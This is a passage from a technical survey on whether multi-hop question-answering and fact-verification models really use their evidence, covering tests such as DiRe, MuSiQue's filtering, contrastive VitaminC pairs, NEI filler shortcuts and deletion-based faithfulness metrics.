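A more direct test measures how much of its score a particular model can reach when it is never given all the facts at once. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a test a year before the same researchers released MuSiQue. DiRe is short for disconnected reasoning, which means reaching the answer by handling each supporting fact separately, without using one to select or interpret another.

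"Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" (Trivedi et al., 2020) gives the example of a question that asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A model can pick the only fact that mentions the Cold War and the only fact that mentions a country's independence, and answer "India" without comparing the years.

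Let $C$ be all the text the model receives and $F$ the supporting facts in it. The test has four steps:

1. Divide $F$ into two parts, $F_1$ and $F_2$, with at least one fact in each.
2. Run the model once on $C$ without $F_2$ and once on $C$ without $F_1$.
3. Combine the two outputs mechanically. Keep whichever answer the model gave with more confidence, and pool the facts it cited in the two runs.
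4. Compare the result with the correct answer and the gold evidence.

The model cannot use a fact from $F_1$ to interpret one from $F_2$, or the other way round, in either run, and the combination in step 3 involves no reasoning about what the facts mean. If the result is still correct, the model did not need to connect the two parts. There are $2^{n-1}-1$ ways to divide $n$ supporting facts into two parts (only one way if $n=2$), and the model counts as capable of disconnected reasoning if it succeeds with any of them.

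For the Malfunkshun question, each part contains one paragraph. Without the Mother Love Bone paragraph, a model might answer "Malfunkshun" with a confidence of 0.8 and cite sentences 1 and 2. Without the *Return to Olympus* paragraph, it might answer "Mother Love Bone" with a confidence of 0.3 and cite sentences 4, 6 and 7. The combined output, "Malfunkshun" with all five supporting facts, would get full marks on HotpotQA for both answer and evidence.

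A model can also identify most of the right evidence without connecting the facts. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, on inputs that each lacked one of the gold paragraphs. Its pooled citations matched the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the gold sentences with an F1 of 75.7. The ordinary version, which saw all the text, scored 83.9 on sentences.

To measure how much of an existing model's score is open to this explanation, they take the lower of two scores for each question:

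$$\text{disconnected score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(s_i, d_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the model's ordinary score on question $i$ and $d_i$ is its score from the combined outputs. Taking the minimum means that the disconnected score includes only points the model had also earned in the normal way. XLNet's ordinary answer F1 was 71.9, of which the split inputs reproduced 54.4 points. The remaining 17.5 points are Trivedi and colleagues' estimate of what XLNet gained by combining facts. A much simpler model had about the same remainder, so the progress from one to the other was mostly of a kind that doesn't require combining facts.

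They also ran the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. This version scored nearly the same on the split inputs as on the originals, as expected if the test works.

The 17.5 points are the part of the score that the model could not reproduce on the split inputs, which may be more or less than combining facts contributes. The figure is too low if a model that can answer from one paragraph still connects the two when it has both. It is also too low if the model already knows the missing fact and properly connects it with the one it is given, a case that Trivedi and colleagues say their test would penalise unfairly. The figure could be too high if the model sometimes failed on the split inputs only because they looked unusual, but the results hardly changed when Trivedi and colleagues gave it a little training on such inputs.

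### Asking whether the text is sufficient

As a remedy, Trivedi and colleagues proposed also asking the model whether the text contains enough information to answer the question. Each HotpotQA question becomes a group of three versions. Two each lack one of the gold paragraphs, and the third has both but lacks a random distractor, so the model can't use length to tell which text is sufficient. The model gets credit for its answer only if it judges all three versions correctly, so a model that always judges the text sufficient gets no credit.

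Suppose the Cold War fact is missing. A model that handles facts separately might use the next best match, a fact about a war that began in 1950. It still has the fact about India, so its evidence seems complete. A model that compares the dates will find that 1950 and 1947 don't match.

When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on split inputs, it reached an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original task and 40.7 with the sufficiency test. The test therefore prevents much disconnected reasoning, but not all of it, because a model can learn to recognise each supporting fact separately and report whether it is there. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model can't combine facts, since it might do so well when it has them all and still be bad at noticing that one is missing.

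### How MuSiQue filters its questions

MuSiQue tries to prevent shortcuts when the questions are written. Suppose a model answers each sub-question correctly with probability $p$, so that it gets all $k$ hops right with probability $p^k$. Suppose it can also skip to the last sub-question and answer that correctly with probability $r$. If $p$ is 0.9, answering every hop succeeds 81% of the time with two hops but only 66% of the time with four. A shortcut that works 70% of the time would then be the better strategy for a four-hop question. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want $r$ to be below $p^k$.

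One MuSiQue question asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia. Its second sub-question is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" To test the link, Trivedi and colleagues removed the name and gave trained models the rest of the question with ten paragraphs. If the models could still tell that the answer was Hifikepunye Pohamba, the question didn't depend on the first hop. They also checked whether models could answer without any text. In symbols, a question passes if

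$$M(q_i^{m_j}; C) \neq a_i \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_i; \varnothing) \neq a_i,$$

where $M$ is the model, $a_i$ is the answer to sub-question $q_i$, and $q_i^{m_j}$ is that sub-question with the answer to an earlier one, $q_j$, removed. The first condition applies to every link between sub-questions and the second to every sub-question, although in practice the team applied the second only to the opening one.

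Only 26.5% of the later sub-questions passed this filter. The filter is imperfect. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated it on the finished validation set with newly trained models, about a fifth of these sub-questions failed.

They then trained the same kinds of restricted models on equal amounts of data from three datasets. The last column of the table gives the F1 for finding the gold paragraphs without seeing the question, and the others give answer F1:

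| Dataset | People | One paragraph only | Split supporting facts | Gold paragraphs found without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.5 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 83.2 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 92.0 |
| MuSiQue | 78.0 | 32.0 | 37.8 | 0.0 |

Without the filter, the single-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue instead of 32.0. MuSiQue reuses many single-hop questions, so Trivedi and colleagues made sure that no single-hop question appeared in both the training and test sets. With a random split, the model scored 85.1, so this separation mattered even more than the filter.

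The last column matters most for evidence agreement. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model could identify nearly all the gold paragraphs without seeing the question, so those paragraphs must differ recognisably from the distractors. MuSiQue avoids this by using paragraphs that are gold evidence for other single-hop questions as distractors. If the distractors had come from all of Wikipedia, the model's score on MuSiQue would have been 66.4.

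MuSiQue's scores are lower partly because it is harder for every model. The type of model used for the split test scored 47.3 on MuSiQue with all the facts in view and 37.8, or 80% of that, with the facts split. The share was also 80% on 2WikiMultiHopQA (63.4 out of 79.5). The filter did leave more room for improvement by combining facts. People outscored a model with split facts by 40 points on MuSiQue, compared with 16 points on HotpotQA. Models of the time had closed little of the gap on MuSiQue.

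### Plausible false chains

The models in these experiments had all trained on the datasets they were tested on, so they could have learned shortcuts. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) examines whether general-purpose language models, which answer from instructions and a few examples, also use shortcuts.

Bhuiya and colleagues first tested three language models with Jiang and Bansal's added documents and found no drop in performance. Llama-2-70B, for instance, went from an F1 of 53.9 to 54.6. These models evidently didn't find their answers by simple word matching, but that doesn't mean they were combining the facts. When the researchers gave full questions and their sub-questions separately to the smaller Llama-2-13B, it got at least one sub-question wrong for about a fifth of the full questions it answered correctly.

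They therefore built distractors that form a whole chain of reasoning with a wrong answer at the end. One question asks how many people the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games can seat. The construction goes as follows:

1. Split the question into two sub-questions, one about which arena it was and one about its capacity.
2. Change a detail in the first, here "home" to "playoff".
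3. Have GPT-4 write a paragraph that answers the altered sub-question. It placed the playoff games in an invented Maple Leaf Arena.
4. Have it write a second paragraph giving that arena 4,500 seats.

A model that overlooks the word "home" can follow this whole chain. The example isn't perfect, since a playoff game can also be a home game. But Bhuiya and colleagues inspected 232 of their examples and discarded the 13 that contradicted the gold paragraphs, and people in a user study had no difficulty finding the correct answers.

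Every model did worse with the false chains. The last two columns separate the cases where the false paragraphs formed a connected chain from those where they came from different chains and so didn't lead from one to the other:

| Model | F1, original | F1, false paragraphs | Drop, connected | Drop, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
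| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 |

Adding more false paragraphs lowered scores further. With four, GPT-3.5's score fell from 78.5 to 43.1, and GPT-4's fell by 14 points, even though GPT-4 had helped write the paragraphs.

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models get around multi-hop reasoning in subtler ways than their predecessors did. The false chains are weak evidence for that, and may even be evidence against it. If a model jumps straight to a paragraph with a plausible answer, it shouldn't be affected by whether another false paragraph leads there, but three of the four general-purpose models were. They may have followed the links between paragraphs and missed the detail that should have ruled the chain out, which would be careless multi-hop reasoning rather than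 skipping a hop. However, the two conditions used different questions, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

Newer models seem much harder to mislead in this way. *REALHOP* reports a test of three models from 2026 on 300 of Bhuiya and colleagues' questions, each with two connected false paragraphs. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.7% correctly, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max both answered 88.3%. The same models scored between 80.7% and 82.3% on a separate sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions. Because the samples differ, the higher scores don't show that the false paragraphs helped, but there is no sign of the large drops seen in 2024.

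REALHOP's own false chains are more demanding. They use a relation close to the right one, such as a nephew in place of a son. On 73 of its rewritten MuSiQue questions, adding these chains cut the average accuracy of six earlier models from 58.8% to 19.5%. GPT-4o fell from 68.5% to 16.4%. The three 2026 models fell only from 93.0% to 82.8% on average. On the full set of 790 questions, about two-thirds of their wrong answers matched the answer at the end of a false chain.

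According to the REALHOP paper, the earlier models' lower accuracy on the rewritten questions shows that these questions are harder, but not that the models had relied on shortcuts in the original ones. A model could have combined the facts correctly when there was one chain to follow and then failed to choose between several.

*CRiT-QA* (2026) uses a language model to generate a set of false chains for every question, each departing from the correct chain at a different hop. If a model gives the answer at the end of a false chain, researchers can see which hop probably misled it. The correct chain is itself counterfactual, so a model that answers from memory instead of the text should also get the question wrong.

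## Can a model judge a claim without reading the evidence?

A shortcut on HotpotQA lets a model answer from part of the text, while on FEVER a model can often reach the right verdict from the claim alone. If a model that does this also returns a complete gold evidence set, it gets full credit under the FEVER score, even though its verdict didn't depend on that evidence.

### Clues in the wording of false claims

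FEVER's annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, and negation is a simple way to do that. The interface discouraged the word "not", but annotators could still write that someone "failed to" or "refused to" do something. True claims mostly repeated what Wikipedia reports, which is usually what people did, so negative wording became a sign that a claim was false.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to judge FEVER claims without any evidence. It was right on 61.7% of the development claims, compared with 33.3% for giving the same verdict every time. NSMN, the system Nie and colleagues used to win the first FEVER competition, reads the evidence and scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

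To find the phrases that gave the verdict away, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of words by local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}.$$

Here $p(l \mid w)$ is how often verdict $l$ applies when phrase $w$ appears in the claim, and $p(l)$ is how often it applies in general. The factor $p(w,l)$, the frequency of the phrase and verdict together, keeps very rare phrases from topping the list. These are some of the phrases that ranked highest for Refuted:

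| Phrase in the claim | Refuted, training claims | Refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |

Across the whole of FEVER, only about 23% of claims are Refuted.

A claim-only model might also have learned some of the facts from other text. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its success did not depend on outside knowledge. BERT's success might have depended more on outside knowledge, since BERT had already been trained on Wikipedia.

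A claim's wording helps most in telling Supported from Refuted. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. With all three verdicts, the model scored 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% with evidence. Without the NEI claims, the scores were 79.09% and 92.24%. Evidence improved the results in both cases, but a model could still appear fairly good at fact-checking without it.

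### Pairing each claim with opposing evidence

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the wording of a claim is no help. They took a FEVER claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact. Each claim can then go with either piece of evidence:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
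|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

In the symmetric set, each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, and each piece of evidence supports one claim and refutes another. A model that reads only the claim or only the evidence can therefore do no better than chance. The set contains 956 claim-evidence pairs, built from 239 original pairs. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdict 94% of the time, so the invented evidence was clear enough for human readers.

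Three models trained on FEVER did much worse on the new pairs than on ordinary Supported and Refuted claims:

| Model | Ordinary FEVER claims | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

These scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but the models still made some use of the evidence. The last column covers only the three new pairs in each group of four. A model that judges by the claim's wording alone and gets the original pair right would score 33% on the new pairs. It would misjudge the original claim when the evidence changes, and it would give the new claim the same verdict with both pieces of evidence, which is correct for only one of them. NSMN had judged all the original pairs correctly, so its score of 58.7% means that it responded to the evidence fairly often.

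The give-away phrases also explain only part of the drop. Schuster and colleagues retrained BERT with extra weight on claims that contained such a phrase but didn't have the verdict it usually goes with. In the reweighted data, "did not" went with Refuted only 35% of the time, close to chance for three verdicts. BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose by just 3.3 points, to 61.6%.

A broader correction, described in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), did better. It trains a main model together with one that is given only the claim, and multiplies their predictions during training so that the main model learns little from claims the claim-only model already gets right. This raised accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports the rise as 56.49% to 66.25%, still far below the model's 84.46% on ordinary claims.

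Some of the remaining errors may come from memorised knowledge. One piece of invented evidence states that Aristotle never visited Athens, and a model trained on Wikipedia may answer from what it learned there instead. This problem applies more directly to general language models than the problem of give-away phrases does. A model that was never trained on FEVER's labels is unlikely to associate "failed to" with Refuted, but it may well have learned where Aristotle lived.

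### Claims written to defeat fact-checkers

The second FEVER competition, FEVER 2.0, invited people to look for any kind of weakness in fact-checking systems. *TMLab* (2019), a paper by one of the teams, describes the competition's three stages. Builders submitted systems, breakers wrote claims to defeat them, and fixers tried to repair the systems.

The organisers scored each set of claims by its potency, roughly how often the systems failed on it, multiplied by the share of claims that were well formed and had the right verdict and evidence. One set listed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) had a potency of 84.81%, but only 78.80% of its claims met those conditions, so its adjusted potency was 66.83%. Without the adjustment, a team could score well by submitting claims with wrong labels.

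Multi-hop claims were especially effective. *DeSePtion* (2020) reports a potency of 88% for its Supported multi-hop claims and 93% for its Refuted ones. These failures are weaker evidence about claim-only verdicts than results on the symmetric set, because the systems also had to search for the evidence, which is harder for multi-hop claims.

The systems also ranked differently in the competition's sample evaluation, reported in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019). Papelo, fourth in the first competition, did best on claims altered by simple rules, and UCL's system overtook UNC's, which had come first. Bekoulis and colleagues advise anyone building a practical fact-checker not to test it only on FEVER.

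### Two versions of one Wikipedia sentence

The symmetric set is small, and people had to invent its evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, found a much larger supply of opposing evidence in Wikipedia's edit history. In one sentence, for example, editors changed the sales figure for the Prius family of cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old version refutes a claim that sales exceeded 5 million, and the new version supports it.

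Their dataset, VitaminC, draws on more than 100,000 such edits. Where possible, annotators wrote two claims for each edit, one supported by each version of the sentence. They tried not to copy exact figures, because copying would make a claim share more words with the sentence that supports it. The team also added altered FEVER evidence like that in the symmetric set, bringing the total to nearly 489,000 claim-evidence pairs.

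After training on FEVER, the base version of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, scored 95.07% on FEVER and 54.78% on the real Wikipedia edits. When given contrasting evidence for FEVER claims, it changed its verdict only 56% of the time. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised that rate to 86% and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than a percentage point. For a larger version of ALBERT, the rate rose from 65% to 91%.

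That larger version had scored 87.08% on the symmetric set after training on FEVER alone, compared with BERT's 58.3% in 2019. The two papers may have used different versions of the test, but the gap is large enough to suggest that classifiers trained on the same biased claims can differ greatly in how much they use the evidence.

### Do general language models read the evidence?

VitaminC is also a good test for general language models. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) selected 5,227 pairs in which the two versions of the evidence differ only by a number and require opposite verdicts. A model that ignored the evidence would give the same verdict both times, so it would never get both right. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, got both verdicts right for 84.25% of the pairs without extra training, so it must have been using the evidence most of the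 time.

Further training can improve this or make it much worse:

| Extra training for Qwen3-8B | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|
| None | 84.25% |
| Real-world claims, some with altered numbers | 54.45% |
| VitaminC | 96.56% |
| Both | 97.15% |

The model trained on altered claims had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough to judge the claims in its training data. It accepted evidence of \$24.9 million as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than \$25 million.

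Aarnes and Setty also trained Qwen3-8B on the same real-world claims, unaltered. It then correctly accepted 95.83% of the true claims in the test set. But when they made those claims false by changing the numbers in them, but not the evidence, it rejected only 8.65%. Without this training, the model rejected 62.80%. Ordinary training on fact-checking data had taught the model to recognise true claims by something other than their numbers.

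OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, also without extra training, rejected 73.96% of the altered claims. This average probably understates its reliability, because it includes claims whose numbers had been replaced by rows of "#" symbols, and the model rejected only 17% of those. Aarnes and Setty count them as false, but a claim with its number missing is arguably impossible to check rather than false. When claims were altered to give a different number or range, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected between 86% and 93% of them.

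### An evidence swap with GPT-2

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) kept FEVER claims fixed and swapped their evidence. In their main result, predictions matched the label for the new evidence about 46% of the time and the original label about 23%. The experiment was too narrow to measure how often language models follow evidence in general.

The model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on 50,000 FEVER examples. The two percentages come from a simple classifier attached to GPT-2, not from the verdicts GPT-2 wrote. The classifier's only input was the internal states GPT-2 produced while processing the evidence. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and the evidence came before the claim, so these states could contain no information about the claim, and the classifier had to guess the verdict without it. Its 46% is about the same as its accuracy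 on ordinary examples (44%), as one would expect if changing the evidence just gave it a new passage to guess from.

Other classifiers used states that could reflect both the claim and the evidence. They were right on about 84% of ordinary examples, but after the evidence passage was swapped, they matched the new passage's label only 34% of the time and kept the original label about 45% of the time. This is better evidence that the claim's wording mattered more than it should. But if the new passage was unrelated to the claim, the right verdict would be "not enough information" (NEI), whatever label had come with the passage.

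A 16-million-parameter model trained from scratch gave very different results. A classifier that used its states for the whole text was 99.0% accurate and matched the new label in 98.2% of swaps. That accuracy is surprising for such a small model, since the larger ALBERT reached 96.47% on FEVER. The small model's input may have contained some other clue to the label. The experiment shows little about general language models, and the VitaminC pairs are a better test of whether they use evidence.

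### What stands in for the missing evidence?

NEI claims cause a separate problem because FEVER records no evidence for them. Anyone training a model to compare claims with evidence therefore has to supply some text. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, for example, sampled neutral text from the Wikipedia article that a keyword search ranked highest for the claim. A model may learn to recognise the supplied text instead of judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

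Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, test for this with a method they call NEI-CAP. They applied it mainly to SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims, and compared five kinds of filler:

- a placeholder, meaning a fixed or empty marker for "no evidence"
- sentences from predictable positions in a document
- text about an unrelated subject
- near-misses, which share many words with the claim but don't settle it
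- passages from a document cited for the claim, but not the ones that settle it

They trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on one kind of filler at a time and tested it on all five. The Supported and Refuted examples stayed comparable throughout. The table gives the F1 for recognising NEI, and the last column gives the share of hard cases, checked by people, that the model recognised:

| Filler in training | Placeholder | Predictable position | Unrelated | Near-miss | Cited document | Hard cases |
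|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Predictable position | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Unrelated | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 22% |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 69% |
| Cited document | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 68% |
| All five | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 92% |

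A model trained on placeholders scored perfectly on placeholders and zero on related but insufficient text. This happened in all five training runs with each of three models (DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT).

The placeholder-trained model had probably learned that short evidence means NEI. The evidence for Supported and Refuted claims in these tests averaged about 265 tokens (words or parts of words). Placeholders had 2 tokens and the predictable-position filler had about 22, while the other three kinds were much longer. In a separate test, the insufficient evidence came from the same document as the real evidence and averaged 24 tokens. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised 90% of those NEI cases, even though the text was about the right subject.

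The hard cases come from 250 near-miss and cited-document examples checked by two annotators. They found that the evidence did settle the claim in 27 of them and judged 195 of the remaining 223 to be hard. Qiu and colleagues used the 54 hard cases that had no overlap with the training data. The placeholder-trained model labelled none of these NEI (not enough information). It labelled 87% Supported and 13% Refuted. On average, it gave NEI a probability of only 1.3% and split the rest fairly evenly between Supported (54%) and Refuted (45%).

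With 54 cases, the true recognition rate could be as high as 6.6%, which would still be very poor. Small differences between the better training methods are less certain.

Qiu and colleagues included placeholders as an extreme case because they make a shortcut easy to learn. How badly a FEVER system has this problem depends on its filler. They report the same fall from 1.000 to zero on FEVER itself, but for a simple word-frequency classifier rather than a language model. On HoVer, a classifier trained with placeholders never answered NEI when one of the facts needed for a multi-hop claim was missing, and it labelled 43% of these claims Supported.

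Qiu and colleagues then tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first with instructions only and then after fine-tuning on 831 examples, of which 294 were NEI:

| Training for Qwen2.5-7B | NEI F1, placeholder | NEI F1, near-miss and cited document | Hard cases recognised | Refuted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96% | 0.532 |
| Placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1% | 0.645 |
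| Near-misses and cited documents | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90% | 0.784 |
| All five kinds | 0.955 | 0.817 | 86% | 0.795 |

Given only instructions, Qwen did not have the small classifiers' problem, but part of its success on the hard cases came from answering NEI too often. It answered NEI 45% of the time in the main tests, when the correct share was 34.5%, and it missed many Refuted claims. The models trained on more varied filler recognised slightly fewer hard cases but were better at telling the three verdicts apart.

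Fewer than 300 placeholder examples were enough to make Qwen fail almost as completely as DeBERTa. This is the clearest sign that the problem can carry over to general language models, but it comes from one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues had also planned to include Llama-3.1-8B, but its verdicts depended too much on the order of the labels in the prompt.

An overall NEI score can hide this failure if the test uses the same filler as the training data. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a separate score for each kind of filler, and how often a model labels a claim Supported or Refuted when the evidence is insufficient.

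## Does the answer change when the supporting facts are removed?

The VitaminC pairs test what a model does when its evidence changes, while a deletion test checks what it does when evidence is missing. If a model answers "Malfunkshun" and cites the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, a tester can delete that paragraph and ask again. Neither a changed nor an unchanged answer shows for certain whether the model relied on the paragraph, but deletion tests still come closer than evidence agreement to testing what produced an answer.

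### Deleting the cited text, or everything else

ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, has two deletion scores. Suppose a model reads an input $x$, chooses the answer $j$ and marks part of the text, $r$, as its reason. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability it gives to $j$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the marked text is removed, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only the marked text is kept. If the model based its answer on the marked text, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, despite its name, should be close to zero.

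Say a model is 95% confident that the claim about Claire Danes's husband is Supported. Its confidence falls to 60% without the two sentences it marked, and to 90% with only those two sentences. Comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. If its confidence had stayed at 94% without the two sentences, comprehensiveness would be only 0.01. That would mean something else, such as another sentence or the wording of the claim, was enough for the verdict.

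For FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues took one BERT-based model and ranked the words in its input by importance in several ways. They deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results, then did the same for keeping only those words. The agreement column shows how well each ranking matched the words that annotators had marked:

| Ranking method | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
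|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (the model's internal weights on words) | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients (sensitivity to small changes) | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Attention and gradients did little better than a random ranking. LIME did much better, but the test favours it because LIME also works by altering the input and watching how the predictions change. On film reviews, the attention ranking matched the annotators best (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME), but deleting LIME's top words reduced the model's confidence more (0.187, against 0.129 for attention).

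ERASER's version of FEVER contains only Supported and Refuted claims, so a model must give one of those verdicts even when the evidence is missing, and it can often be correct. One system in the benchmark selects part of the text and passes only that part to the component that gives the verdict. When the system was trained without gold evidence, its selections had no measurable overlap with that evidence, but its verdict F1 was 0.718, compared with 0.719 when it was trained with gold evidence. DeYoung and colleagues consider such systems faithful by construction because we know which text the verdict component received. This rules out reliance on the rest of the text, but the component may still have based many verdicts on the wording of the claims.

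*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that deleting words also leaves text unlike anything in the training data, which alone may make a model less confident. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that, on film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52.4 points for an ordinary model and 45.8 for one that had also trained on inputs with hidden words. The two models were about equally accurate on complete reviews, so the unfamiliar input probably caused some of the ordinary model's loss of confidence.

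### Do fact-checkers notice missing evidence?

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, reduced this problem by deleting either whole sentences or grammatically optional phrases. One FEVER claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, but the evidence gives the year as 1935. Without the words "in 1935", the evidence still reads normally but no longer settles the claim, so the right verdict becomes "not enough info" (NEI).

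"Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence" (Atanasova et al., 2022) tests whether BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT change their verdicts when part of the evidence is deleted. The models were trained on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, and the test used only claims that all three judged correctly with the full evidence. From the results, 3,000 deletions were selected for annotation. In a third of them all three models kept their verdict, in another third all three switched to "not enough information", and in the rest the models disagreed. Annotators judged whether the remaining evidence was still enough to verify the claim, and agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.81).

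When all three models switched to NEI, they were right in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three kept their verdict, they were wrong to do so in 430 of 1,000:

| What the researchers deleted | Needed evidence was gone | Remaining text repeated it | Deleted text was irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, sentences | 119 | 20 | 61 |
| FEVER, phrases | 51 | 3 | 146 |
| HoVer, sentences | 156 | 12 | 32 |
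| HoVer, phrases | 55 | 6 | 139 |
| VitaminC, phrases | 49 | 5 | 146 |
| All | 430 | 46 | 524 |

Without the annotators, a tester might have counted all 1,000 cases as failures to use the evidence, but the models were right to keep their verdict in 570 of them. Even whole gold sentences were often unnecessary, as in 81 of the 200 FEVER cases. The researchers chose equal numbers of each outcome, so the 43% is not an estimate of how often models miss a gap in general.

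The models did worst on HoVer sentences, perhaps because HoVer's claims need several hops and a model has to check that none is missing. The models detected 63% of the gaps left by removing dates but only 21% of those left by removing adverbs. For example, if the claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised a screenplay, they tended not to notice when "heavily" was removed from the evidence.

Atanasova and colleagues suspected that the models were judging from the claim alone or from memory. With no evidence, BERT still gave a verdict other than "not enough information" (NEI) in 36% of the HoVer cases, while all three models did so in fewer than 4% of the FEVER and VitaminC cases. The low FEVER and VitaminC figures may understate how much the claim's wording affects the models' verdicts. A model that treats an empty evidence field as a sign of NEI, like the ones Qiu and colleagues trained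 on placeholders, might still judge by the claim's wording when the field contains text.

ALBERT detected missing evidence most often but was also the worst at identifying evidence that was still sufficient. On a test that counted only changed verdicts, it would have scored higher for answering "not enough info" (NEI) too readily.

### Removing one hop at a time

The rewritten MuSiQue questions in *REALHOP* come with a deletion test, which the paper also applies to existing benchmarks. The test starts with the questions a model answers correctly when it has all the text. A tester deletes the evidence for one hop, asks again, puts the evidence back, and repeats this for each of the other hops. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the average share of these deletions that stop the model from giving the correct answer:

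$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i \in I^+}\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h \in H_i}(1 - D_{ih}).$$

Here $I^+$ is the set of questions the model initially answered correctly, $H_i$ is the set of hops in question $i$, and $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without the evidence for hop $h$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers three questions correctly. In the first question, one of two deletions matters; in the second, neither of two does; in the third, two of three do. The BNR is the average of these fractions, (1/2 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or about 39%. Pooling all seven deletions would give 3/7, or about 43%, because the three-hop question would count for more.

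The paper reports results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 from each of four other sets. Two of these contain false chains of reasoning: FalseCoTQA, here built on MuSiQue, and the HotpotQA questions with plausible distractors from Bhuiya and colleagues. The table averages the three models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, other text deleted | Accuracy, one hop's evidence deleted | BNR |
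|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

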